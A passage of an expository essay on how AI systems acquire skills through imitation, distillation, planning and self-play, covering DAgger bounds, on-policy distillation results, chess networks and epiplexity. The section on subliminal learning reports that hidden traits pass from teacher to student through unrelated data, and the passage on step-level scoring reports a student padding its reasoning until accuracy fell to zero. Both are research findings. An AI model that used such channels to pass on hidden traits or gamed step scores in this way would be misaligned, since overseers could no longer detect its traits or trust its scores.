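With DAgger, the extra cost is roughly *uTε*, where *T* is the length of the task and *ε* is the error rate in situations the copier itself reaches. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If a single mistake ruins everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation. DAgger also requires a demonstrator who can answer questions, so it can't be used with recordings alone.

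### When errors do not compound

Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is less common than researchers had thought. They prove that with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, behaviour cloning falls short of the demonstrator's expected total reward by at most

8*R* ln(2|Π|/*δ*) / *n*.

Here *R* is the highest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound, so with a million candidate policies and *δ* = 1%, about 15,300 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of the maximum reward, whether the task has ten steps or 10,000.

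The proof is based on whole attempts instead of single steps. Suppose a copier completes 99% of its attempts without once departing from what the demonstrator would do. In each of the others, it can lose at most the maximum reward, so its average shortfall is at most 1% of that maximum. We can look for departures in either the demonstrator's attempts or the copier's, because the two face the same situations until they first disagree.

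Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, but it assumes a fixed error rate per step and covers the worst case. If a candidate policy's errors are spread over many attempts, long demonstrations give the learner more chances to notice them. If the errors are concentrated in a few attempts, most attempts contain none. Either way, the share of attempts with an error need not grow with task length.

The result depends on three conditions, and the copier does worse if any of them fails:

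- **The learner considers a policy that matches the demonstrator's.** If none of its candidates does, the remaining error can grow with the length of the task.
- **The demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation.** If it sometimes acts at random, halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.
- **The same rules apply at every step.** If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with the length. If the maximum reward grows with the length too, the quadratic growth returns.

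Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and the video game BeamRider. The copier's shortfall, measured as a share of the demonstrator's reward, didn't grow significantly when they made the tasks longer. But it grew with length in a task where a language model had to close brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complex as the sequences got longer.

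They also prove that under these conditions, questioning the demonstrator as DAgger does can't improve the guarantee in general. It can still help a lot in particular cases. For example, a learner might be able to find out which policy the demonstrator is using by asking what it would do in a place it never visits, which no recording would show.

### What the recording leaves out

Sometimes the demonstrator knows something that the recording doesn't contain. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the one that pays can change each day. The demonstrator reads a note that names the right button and presses it ten times, but the recordings include only the presses. A copier learns that the first press is equally likely to be left or right, and that every later press repeats the first. On its own, it picks a button at random and keeps pressing it even if it pays nothing. It averages 5 payouts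 in ten presses, while a player who switches after a failure averages 9.5.

The copier treats its own first press as evidence about which button pays. That inference was reasonable for the demonstrator's press, since the demonstrator had read the note, but the copier's press contains no such information. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because none of them shows what to do after a failure.

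DAgger does help here if the copier can see the payouts. Whenever the copier's first press fails, the demonstrator tells it to press the other button, so it learns to switch. Including the note in the recordings would help more, because the copier could then earn 10.

Language models have the same difficulty. Someone who writes that a parcel weighs 3.2 kilograms has usually weighed it, but the text doesn't include the weighing. A model that copies such sentences learns to state weights without measuring anything. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article *On-Policy Distillation* similarly warns that a student model can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

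### Copying a model's probabilities

A human demonstrator shows only the action they took, but a teacher model also calculates a probability for every token it could have written. If *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for the token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the student's, the loss at each position is

Σ_v *p*(*v*) log₂(1/*q*(*v*)).

One way to distill a teacher model into a student is to train the student with a loss that is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's. The other is to fine-tune the student on answers the teacher writes, which works even if the developers can't see the teacher's probabilities.

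Both versions have the same target, since the teacher's text contains each token about as often as its probabilities imply, but sampled text is noisier. If the teacher would answer "yes" to some question 70% of the time, its probabilities give that figure directly, while an estimate from 2,100 sampled answers is typically still off by a percentage point.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers has the same weakness as other recordings, because the student never practises continuing from its own mistakes. *On-policy distillation* adapts DAgger's solution to language models. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens in that context. The score of a token is

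log₂ *p*(token) − log₂ *q*(token).

A token scores −5.6 if the student gave it a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 1%, and zero if both give it the same probability. Training makes tokens with low scores less likely. The average score over the student's own writing, with its sign reversed, is the *reverse KL divergence*, which measures how far the student is from the teacher.

In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student model was asked a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and it did the arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher model gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. A single pass-or-fail grade would have given every token the same score.

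The article estimates that the number of bits per attempt grows with the length of the answer, because every token gets its own score. But the teacher can only score what the student writes, so if the student never begins a correct approach, the scores can't lead it to one. Thinking Machines Lab therefore usually fine-tunes the student on worked solutions first, so that it sometimes writes as the teacher would.

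The scores also measure agreement with the teacher rather than correctness, so the student scores well when it repeats the teacher's mistakes. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of a paper on the method's failures, reports that scoring each token separately is brittle on long tasks.

### What distillation saves

Thinking Machines Lab started with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned from 400,000 worked solutions and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. The researchers extrapolated from its progress that it would need about two million solutions to reach 70%. With on-policy distillation, it reached 70% using about 77,000 prompts. Based on the extrapolation, they calculate that distillation took nine times less computing power than training on solutions that already existed, and about 30 times less if a teacher would have had to write them.

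The article also quotes results from the developers of Qwen3, who tried reward training and on-policy distillation after a first round of ordinary distillation:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Reward training | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In a more direct comparison of reward training and distillation, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model by reward, then used the result to teach the original base model. The student reached the same AIME score in fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for reward training, and used 50 to 100 times less computation.

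This saving applies only to learning the skill a second time, because producing the teacher required reward training. If finding the skill takes 100 units of effort, copying it takes one or two more. The article suggests that most of the effort in reward training goes into searching for a good strategy, and that passing the strategy on then takes little effort.

The students' practice problems mattered surprisingly little. In another run, the student made 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem and came close to the teacher's AIME score. One problem can't teach that much mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the teacher's scoring of those attempts and from what the base model already knew.

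If distillation delivers more bits than reward training, the student might need more trainable parameters to store them. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project at Stanford University, tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters that started at 37.5% on mathematics problems. Each figure is an average of three runs:

| Signal | Training all parameters | Smallest LoRA correction |
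|---|---|---|
| One pass or fail per answer | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| One score per reasoning step (best point) | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| One teacher score per token | 42.0% | 42.7% |

The smallest correction did as well as full training with all three signals, so the prediction failed. Each run had only 1,600 attempts, and the base model could already solve many of the problems, so the experiment doesn't show how large a correction a new skill would need.

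Distillation also did worse than a pass-or-fail signal, even though it gave the student far more numbers. Gernitis attributes this to the pass-or-fail signal rewarding correct answers, while the teacher's scores rewarded only resemblance to the teacher. The length limit may also have contributed, since the teacher's answers averaged about 3,200 tokens and the student had to stop after 1,536. Step-by-step scores, which came from a model that judged how plausible each step looked, led the student to write more and more steps until it ran out of space before answering, and its accuracy fell to zero.

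### Small models taught by DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared the two routes on a larger scale. It first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for reasoning in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company then built DeepSeek-R1 with a mixture of reward training and fine-tuning, and distilled it into several smaller models.

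The smaller models learned by ordinary fine-tuning on R1's text, without rewards. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on the AIME after training on 800,000 prompts from R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the distilled models outperformed a small model that received the same kind of reward training directly.

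Coverage is a likely reason the distilled models did better, because they were trained on reasoning that a small model might rarely produce on its own. The comparison therefore favours distillation for a developer with access to a strong teacher. It doesn't show that reward training is unnecessary, because R1's own skill came partly from millions of scored attempts.

Reward can also affect the text a student model copies, even if the student never receives the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek had a model write many answers and kept the best for a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 samples. Discarding the other answers has much the same effect as giving them a reward of zero, a point MIT also makes about the distillation step in Iterative RandOpt.

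### A chess network taught by Stockfish

A teacher can be a chess engine rather than a network that predicts text. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16 to teach chess to a network that never looks ahead. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish examine each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years to compute.

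The network learned to predict these estimates. Given a position and a move, it predicts which of 128 ranges the chance of winning falls into. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the best.

Each estimate can provide up to seven bits, and the positions had about 29 legal moves on average, so one position can provide up to about 200 bits. Stockfish's choice of move alone would provide at most five. The estimates actually provide less than the maximum because many of them are easy to predict from the others.

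The researchers trained networks of different sizes and had them play against each other and Stockfish:

| Player | Looks ahead | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

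The largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. It can't have memorised most of the chess puzzles it was tested on, because only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data. It had learned to estimate in one step much of what Stockfish finds by searching.

The copy was still rated 412 points below its teacher, which means an expected score of about 8.5% in games between them. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap might take a different network design or better training instead of more parameters. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) notes that Ruoss's group was trying to distil a search method, not to build the strongest possible player.

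### Merging specialists and learning from oneself

In 2026, developers began to use distillation widely to combine skills. A model trained by reward in one field after another tends to lose earlier skills during later stages. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that many AI companies instead train a separate copy of the model by reward for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and then use all the copies as teachers for one student. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 this way, and Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and differ from it only in their extra training.

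The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on the company's internal documents, which raised the model's score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, while the document score rose to 41%.

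The software company Cursor trained Composer 2.5 using the same model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees a hint about how to behave, and the student learns to behave as if it had read the hint too. The new information comes from the hint, and the model already has the ability to act on it.

LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student model learned from its teacher to reason more briefly without losing performance. The student needed no reward for the task, and it didn't matter how the teacher had acquired the habit.

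### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copying can also transfer traits that aren't visible in the data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) call *subliminal learning*. They prompted a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. The effect generally didn't appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

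A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a question about numbers is *a* + *b*, and its answer to a question about animals is *b*. The teacher and the student start with the same values, then someone raises the teacher's *b* by 1 to change its answer about animals. This also raises its answer about numbers by 1. When the student is trained by gradient descent to match the teacher's answer about numbers, its *a* and *b* rise by ½ each, because both affect that answer equally. Its answer about animals therefore rises by ½, although it was trained only on the question about numbers.

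The same reasoning applies to larger models, at least for small changes. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small parameter changes into changes in the outputs on the training questions. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *J*Δ. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this direction and Δ is

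Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the questions are about, and nearly always moves at least slightly towards it. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because the same change can then have different effects in each.

Removing every mention of a trait from a teacher's text may therefore not stop the student from acquiring it. The student needs little data because it already shares nearly everything with the teacher and only has to learn the difference.

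### Where the skills were put to the test

None of the copiers in these experiments had to discover which actions work. Each skill goes back to a process that tried out the consequences or calculated them:

| Copied skill | Demonstrator or teacher | Source of the information about what works |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking (Foster and colleagues) | A network trained by reward | Rewards in the simulator |
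| Super Mario Bros. (Ross and colleagues) | A planning program | Calculated results of possible moves |
| Mathematics (DeepSeek's small models) | DeepSeek-R1 | Checks of R1's final answers |
| Chess (Ruoss and colleagues) | Stockfish 16 | Looking ahead from each position |

A copied skill can be copied again. Stockfish's network had already learned from the experts' handwritten formula, so the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also inherited something from human players, although it was trained only on Stockfish's numbers.

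These skills all fit the historical reading of the claim that capabilities require reward information, but the learners that copied them didn't receive that information as reward. The loss also doesn't distinguish between tested and untested behaviour. The student copied the owl-loving model's preference even though that preference had never helped the model do anything.

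## Skills computed from a model of the environment

An agent that can predict the results of its actions doesn't need to copy anyone. It can *plan*, which means comparing its options in advance and choosing the one with the best predicted result. It makes these predictions with a *world model*, an internal model of what follows from each action.

Planning splits reward information into the environment's *dynamics* (what each action leads to in each situation) and the goal (which outcomes count as success). An agent can get the two from different sources and at different times.

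### Planning a route through a maze

Suppose a maze has five rooms, A, B, C, D and G, and an agent in A can reach G by two routes. The shorter route goes through B, but the door from B to G sticks, so half of all attempts to go through it leave the agent in B. The longer route goes through C and then D, and its doors always open. The agent has a map that shows all this and has been told that reaching G earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. It has never moved through the maze or received a reward.

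It can find the best route by *value iteration*. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the most reward the agent can expect from room *s* with *k* moves left. With no moves left this is zero, and otherwise

*V*ₖ(*s*) = max_a [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ_s′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′) ].

Here *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from room *s* to room *s*′, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for the action itself. The dynamics are in *P* and the goal is in *r*. Three rounds of the calculation give these values:

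| Moves left | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |

With one move left, the agent can get a reward only from B or D. With two moves left, the agent in B can try the sticky door twice, which gives it a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 chance of a reward. From A, it should go to B if it has two moves left, because the route through C is too long. If it has three moves left, it should go to C, because that route leads to a certain reward.

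If somebody moves the reward to B, the agent replaces *r* and repeats the calculation with the same map. An agent that had learned the route through C by trial and error would at first keep taking that route and not enter B.

Naming one of five rooms as the goal takes about 2.3 bits. Recording which of the ten pairs of rooms have a door between them takes up to ten bits, and the agent also needs to know how often the sticky door opens. Most of the information is therefore in the map, which the agent can use for every goal.

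Outside a maze, the goal can take much more information to specify. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that the single goal of maximising cleanliness would lead a kitchen robot to develop perception, memory and even social skills. Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could also destroy the utensils and get rid of the children who make the mess. Even with a perfect map of the kitchen, the robot would need to be told what it must not do, what counts as clean (from spotless glasses to the absence of smells) and what matters most when time is short.

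### Exploring before the goal is known

An agent without a map has to make one. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that first explores an environment without seeing any rewards. It then has to stop exploring, and only now learns which reward function it should maximise. Their method has four steps:

1. For each situation and each step of an attempt, the agent invents a reward for being in that situation at that step. It uses an ordinary reward-learning algorithm to find policies that get it there.
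2. The agent repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records where each action leads.
3. It estimates each transition probability from how often the action led to each situation.
4. When it receives the real reward function, it plans with these estimates, for instance by value iteration.

In the first step, the agent learns from invented rewards that depend only on where it ends up. These rewards therefore provide information about the environment's dynamics but none about the real goal. This resembles the "intrinsic curiosity" that tailcalled mentions.

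Some situations are so hard to reach that the agent can't collect enough data about them. If even the best policy reaches a room only once in a million attempts, the agent can ignore that room, because it hardly affects the average reward.

The method needs roughly *H*⁵*S*²*A*/*ε*² attempts, where *S* is the number of situations, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps per attempt and *ε* the allowed shortfall. Jin and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about *H*²*S*²*A*/*ε*² attempts in some environments. Learning for a single goal known in advance takes about *H*²*SA*/*ε*², so preparing for every possible goal takes about *S* times as many attempts in the worst case.

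The extra factor arises because an action can lead to many places. Suppose a button sends the agent to one of 1,000 rooms at random, with slightly unequal probabilities. For a single goal, the agent needs only one number, the average reward after pressing the button. To be ready for any goal, it needs the probability of every room. It can then use the same data for any number of goals. Jin and colleagues leave open whether an agent could prepare with less data for one fixed goal that it can't see while exploring.

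They also point out that learning the rewards usually takes little extra experience, because an agent has to try every important action many times to make a good map, and those trials are enough to learn the rewards as well. But exploring without rewards doesn't make a hard search easy. On the 20-choice lock that only opens or stays shut, an agent still has to try about half a million sequences on average to see it open.

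Later work extended the idea. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) replaces the ordinary reward-learning algorithm with one that reduces the agent's errors for all policies and reward functions at once. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) applies the two phases to environments the agent describes with a set of features.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

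A good map is enough to plan for any goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something close to the converse, which is that an agent competent at many multi-step goals must contain a world model, whether or not anyone gave it one. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its probabilities don't change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
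- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.
- It accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching B and then G, or a choice between several sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

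√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The proof uses goals that work like bets. In the maze, for instance, the agent's goal could be to press one of two buttons and then try the sticky door 100 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds when the door opens at most *k* times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds when the door opens more than *k* times. An ideal agent presses right for every *k* up to 49 and left from 50 onwards, which shows that the door opens about half the time.

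For a door like this and an agent with *δ* = 10%, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points if *n* is 101, and 0.75 points if *n* is 10,001. The agent may still know almost nothing about very rare events, because an error that small can be much larger than their probability. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered more accurate models from agents that could handle longer goals. They recovered accurate models even from agents that fell far short of the competence the theorem assumes.

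They also prove that the theorem does not extend to agents that are perfect only at choosing actions for their immediate results. Such an agent need not contain a world model that anyone could recover from its choices. The machine with the lock's sequence in its code doesn't need a world model either, because it has only one goal.

Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the result still holds if the agent sees only part of the state. It also holds if the agent chooses at random, provided that *δ* is below ½, although the recovered model is then less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals, only those that offer a choice between two sequences.

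These theorems use "contain" in a weak sense. They show what information a capable agent has, but not whether it plans. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorems without ever predicting anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

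They also apply no matter how the agent acquired its skill. Competence at many goals requires detailed information about the dynamics, but that information could have come from reward, observation or a programmer.

### Learning dynamics without a demonstrator

A system can learn dynamics by predicting events that no skilled agent controlled. For example, a model could learn to predict the planets' positions from past observations. Nobody selected the orbits for their results, but an engineer could use the predictions to plan a space probe's route.

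In a discussion of where language models get their abilities, tailcalled argued that most capabilities on Earth exist in humans and not in the environment, because a rock won't build a rocket. A recording of a rock contains no skill to copy, but it can contain information about gravity, which someone who builds a rocket needs. Planning the rocket's flight is still consequentialist, as tailcalled could point out, since the engineer chooses a route for its predicted results. But the engineer's choice didn't produce the information about gravity.

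Commenters in the same discussion also considered a harder case, models trained to predict the amino acid sequences of proteins much as language models are trained to predict text. One commenter argued that such a model learns only the rules that generate its data and does not imitate any consequentialist. tailcalled replied that the model gets its capabilities from evolution, which does select by results.

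Whether evolution supplied the information depends on what the model has learned. Suppose two amino acids touch in a folded protein, and the protein works only if one is large and the other small. If mutation produces all four combinations equally often and natural selection removes the two that fail, the size of one amino acid reveals the size of the other. The surviving sequences therefore contain one bit about the pair that they would lack without selection, so tailcalled is right about this bit.

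When two large amino acids don't fit together, the cause is physics, which would be the same if no organism had ever lived. A model could learn this from the measured shapes of random amino acid chains that natural selection had never filtered. A protein model therefore needs information from evolution to learn which sequences work in organisms, but it could learn how a given sequence folds from other data. If it learns folding only from the sequences of living things, it learns about physics indirectly, through the results of selection.

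### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

A chess player doesn't have to explore to learn the game's dynamics, because the rules specify what every move does. The rules also define the goal by specifying which positions count as a win. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a few hundred bytes are enough to encode these rules.

Planning works almost as it does in the maze. The program picks the move with the highest value on its own turn and assumes that the opponent will pick the move with the lowest, a method called *minimax*. A short program can do this, and it finishes quickly for noughts and crosses. But a computer that evaluated a billion positions per second would need more than 10²³ years to go through every chess position.

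AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess from the rules without any human games. It uses a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win, and it improves by *self-play*:

1. The program looks some moves ahead, using the network to decide which lines to examine and how good they are.
2. It plays complete games against itself with the moves that this search prefers.
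3. It trains the network to predict both the search's choices and the results of the games.
4. It repeats the process with the improved network, which makes the next search better.

After thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, AlphaZero played better than any human. Its network has tens of millions of parameters.

AlphaZero learns from reward, in the form of the results of its games. But those results follow entirely from the rules, the program and the random numbers, so someone with unlimited time to calculate would learn nothing about chess from them. By the counting bound, a learner who knows the rules needs no further bits, because only one environment is left, but a beginner who has read the rules still plays badly.

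### Information that is present but not usable

Shannon's information theory and Kolmogorov complexity imply that a deterministic calculation can't add information, apart from the few bits that describe the calculation. Finzi and colleagues argue that this holds only for an observer with unlimited computing power. An observer with limited power can have information without being able to use it.

For example, a website can store a *hash* of a password, a number that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to turn back into it. Suppose a thief steals the hash of a random 50-bit password. If no other password has the same hash, the hash contains all 50 bits of the password. But if the thief has to try passwords one by one at a million per second, finding the right one takes about 18 years on average. Modern cryptography depends on functions like this being hard to reverse, although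 nobody has proved that they are.

Suppose the locksmith publishes a hash of the 20-choice sequence. A learner can calculate the hashes of all 1,048,576 sequences in about a second, without touching the lock, and then open it on the first attempt instead of after about half a million. AlphaZero is also calculating when it plays against itself. It works out what follows from rules it already has, even though the games look like trial and error.

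### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called *epiplexity* for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Let *X* be the data and *P* a program that assigns probabilities to possible data. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, find the program *P*\* that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))],

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its average surprise at the data. The epiplexity is the length of *P*\*, and the *time-bounded entropy* is the surprise that remains. Epiplexity therefore measures how much structure is worth storing in a model, while the entropy measures what still looks random.

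A record of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives heads and tails equal chances. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. If it turns 256 random bits into a million, the sequence has an entropy of at most 256 bits for an observer with unlimited computing power. If the generator is secure, an observer with limited computing power can't tell the sequence from a million coin tosses, so the calculation has raised the time-bounded entropy to close to a million bits. The epiplexity stays near zero because the sequence contains almost nothing that this observer could learn.

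Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up, over all the training tokens, how much the network's prediction error exceeded its final level. If the error falls steadily from three bits per token to two over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. A more rigorous method usually gives a figure several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly.

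#### What the experiments found

Their first experiment used *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits specify a rule. The researchers trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps:

| Rule | Remaining randomness | Learnable structure |
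|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low |
| 30 | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a network could learn. A large amount of calculation is therefore not enough to produce useful structure.

The second experiment changed only the order of the data. One network was trained on the moves of chess games followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. The first network can work out the position by following the moves, but the second has to infer how the game could have reached that position, which is harder. Data in the second order had more randomness and more epiplexity. After further training, both networks did equally well on chess puzzles, but the one trained with the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

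In a third experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid part of the starting row from the network. The program that generated the data only had to apply the rule, but the network also had to work out what the hidden cells might be. As the researchers hid more cells, epiplexity rose and the computing power needed for training grew exponentially. They compare this to a murder mystery, where the writer can choose the murderer first but a reader has to solve the case to predict the name.

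Finzi and colleagues also compared text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, even though the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Text's high epiplexity may help explain why training on it improves performance on so many other tasks. But they stress that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so a model can learn a lot that is useless for that task.

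#### Back to AlphaZero

Another test with rule 54 is the closest to AlphaZero's situation. Some networks had to predict the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct networks did better. Finzi and colleagues think these networks learned how larger patterns in the rows move and collide. With enough computing power, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, probably because they had learned the short rule and applied it. The epiplexity then dropped sharply.

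In chess, minimax corresponds to applying the short rule, and AlphaZero's network corresponds to knowing the patterns. A player with unlimited time needs only the rules, but one with a few seconds per move also needs a large store of knowledge about positions. That knowledge follows from the rules, but it has to be calculated before a player can use it.

Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as an illustration and don't measure its epiplexity. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least logarithmically with its length. This guarantees far less structure than a large network can store, so their explanation of AlphaZero relies on the small experiments rather than the proof.

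## Whether copied skills can go beyond their source

AlphaZero overtook the best human players because it could test its own moves against the rules of chess. A system that only copies has no such test, and tailcalled expects imitation to stop a little above the best humans. A model can learn from the top people in every field and so become broader than any of them, but on this view it can't gain skills far beyond human ones. tailcalled's reason is that consequentialism is the root of all capabilities. People found out what works by predicting or observing results, natural selection did something similar for their brains, and an imitator copies what they found.

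### Combining sources and averaging out errors

A copier can outperform everyone it learned from without discovering anything. Suppose one person knows the first ten choices of the 20-choice lock and another knows the last ten. Each must guess the other ten, so each opens the lock about once in 1,024 attempts. A copier with both sets of notes opens it every time. This is consistent with the counting bound because the notes together contain all 20 bits.

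Copying can also remove errors. Suppose 101 witnesses saw the lock open, and each remembers any given choice correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. A single witness gets all 20 choices right about once in 27,000 attempts. A copier who gives each answer as often as the witnesses do is no better, but one who picks the most common answer for each choice opens the lock about 65% of the time.

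Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this effect with chess in 2024 and called it *transcendence*. They trained networks to predict moves in human games from Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. With a limit of 1000 or 1300, the networks reached ratings of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 95%. The researchers got this result by lowering the sampling temperature almost to zero, so that the network nearly always played the move to which it gave the highest probability. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's choice. At the normal temperature, the network's play in each position is roughly an average of its sources' play, so it can't be better than the best of them.

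However, a network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, and Zhang and colleagues link this to less variety in the data. Averaging fails if most witnesses misremember the same choice, because the most common answer is then always wrong. It also doesn't help if none of them saw the last choice, because their guesses split evenly.

Two later results with language models fit the same mechanism. Karan and Du improved a model's answers with power sampling, and Shao and colleagues did so by rewarding a model's own most common answer. But both experiments compare a model with itself, so they show that sharpening removes errors, not that the model outperformed the people who wrote its training data.

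### Byrnes's sealed box

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a broader case for a ceiling in February 2026. An AI acting at random would almost never invent new sciences or run innovative companies for years, so something must explain how an AI that did these things found actions that work. Byrnes says that only two explanations succeed in practice, consequentialism and imitation of humans. When a commenter asked why there couldn't be others, he added ordinary programming, which he doesn't expect to get that far, and said he would probably have heard of any other promising approach. His list therefore covers known methods and doesn't prove that no others exist.

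Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. To show what he believes they lack, he imagines sealing millions of them in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity has been through something similar, and people developed language, science and industry without outside help, with much the same brains they had in the Stone Age.

To do the same, the models would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects that their errors would compound. Suppose 5% of the ideas that seem right are wrong, and each idea builds on the one before. The chance that a chain of 100 ideas contains no error is 0.6%. A test that catches 99% of the wrong ideas would raise that chance to about 95%.

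Byrnes concludes that the test must be consequentialist, and that over the centuries the test's influence would replace whatever the models had copied from people. The calculation supports the need for a test, but the test doesn't have to be a reward from the environment. A measurement or a failed proof can also expose a wrong idea.

One reply was that the models could keep notes, as people with poor memories do. Byrnes answered with an example about inventing linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Someone hires people who lived a century before the field existed, and each works for an hour, passes on notes and leaves. Linear algebra consists of many interdependent concepts, such as bases, determinants and eigenvectors. A newcomer needs far more than an hour to absorb the ones already found, so Byrnes thinks nobody would ever get far enough to add the next.

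He applies this to language models in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training text, then put several textbooks on the subject into the prompt. Byrnes predicts the model would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the books. Its parameters no longer change, so it has to make sense of the books afresh for every token it writes. Each time, the information passes through a fixed number of layers, but understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication. He acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment.

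### Copying how people learn

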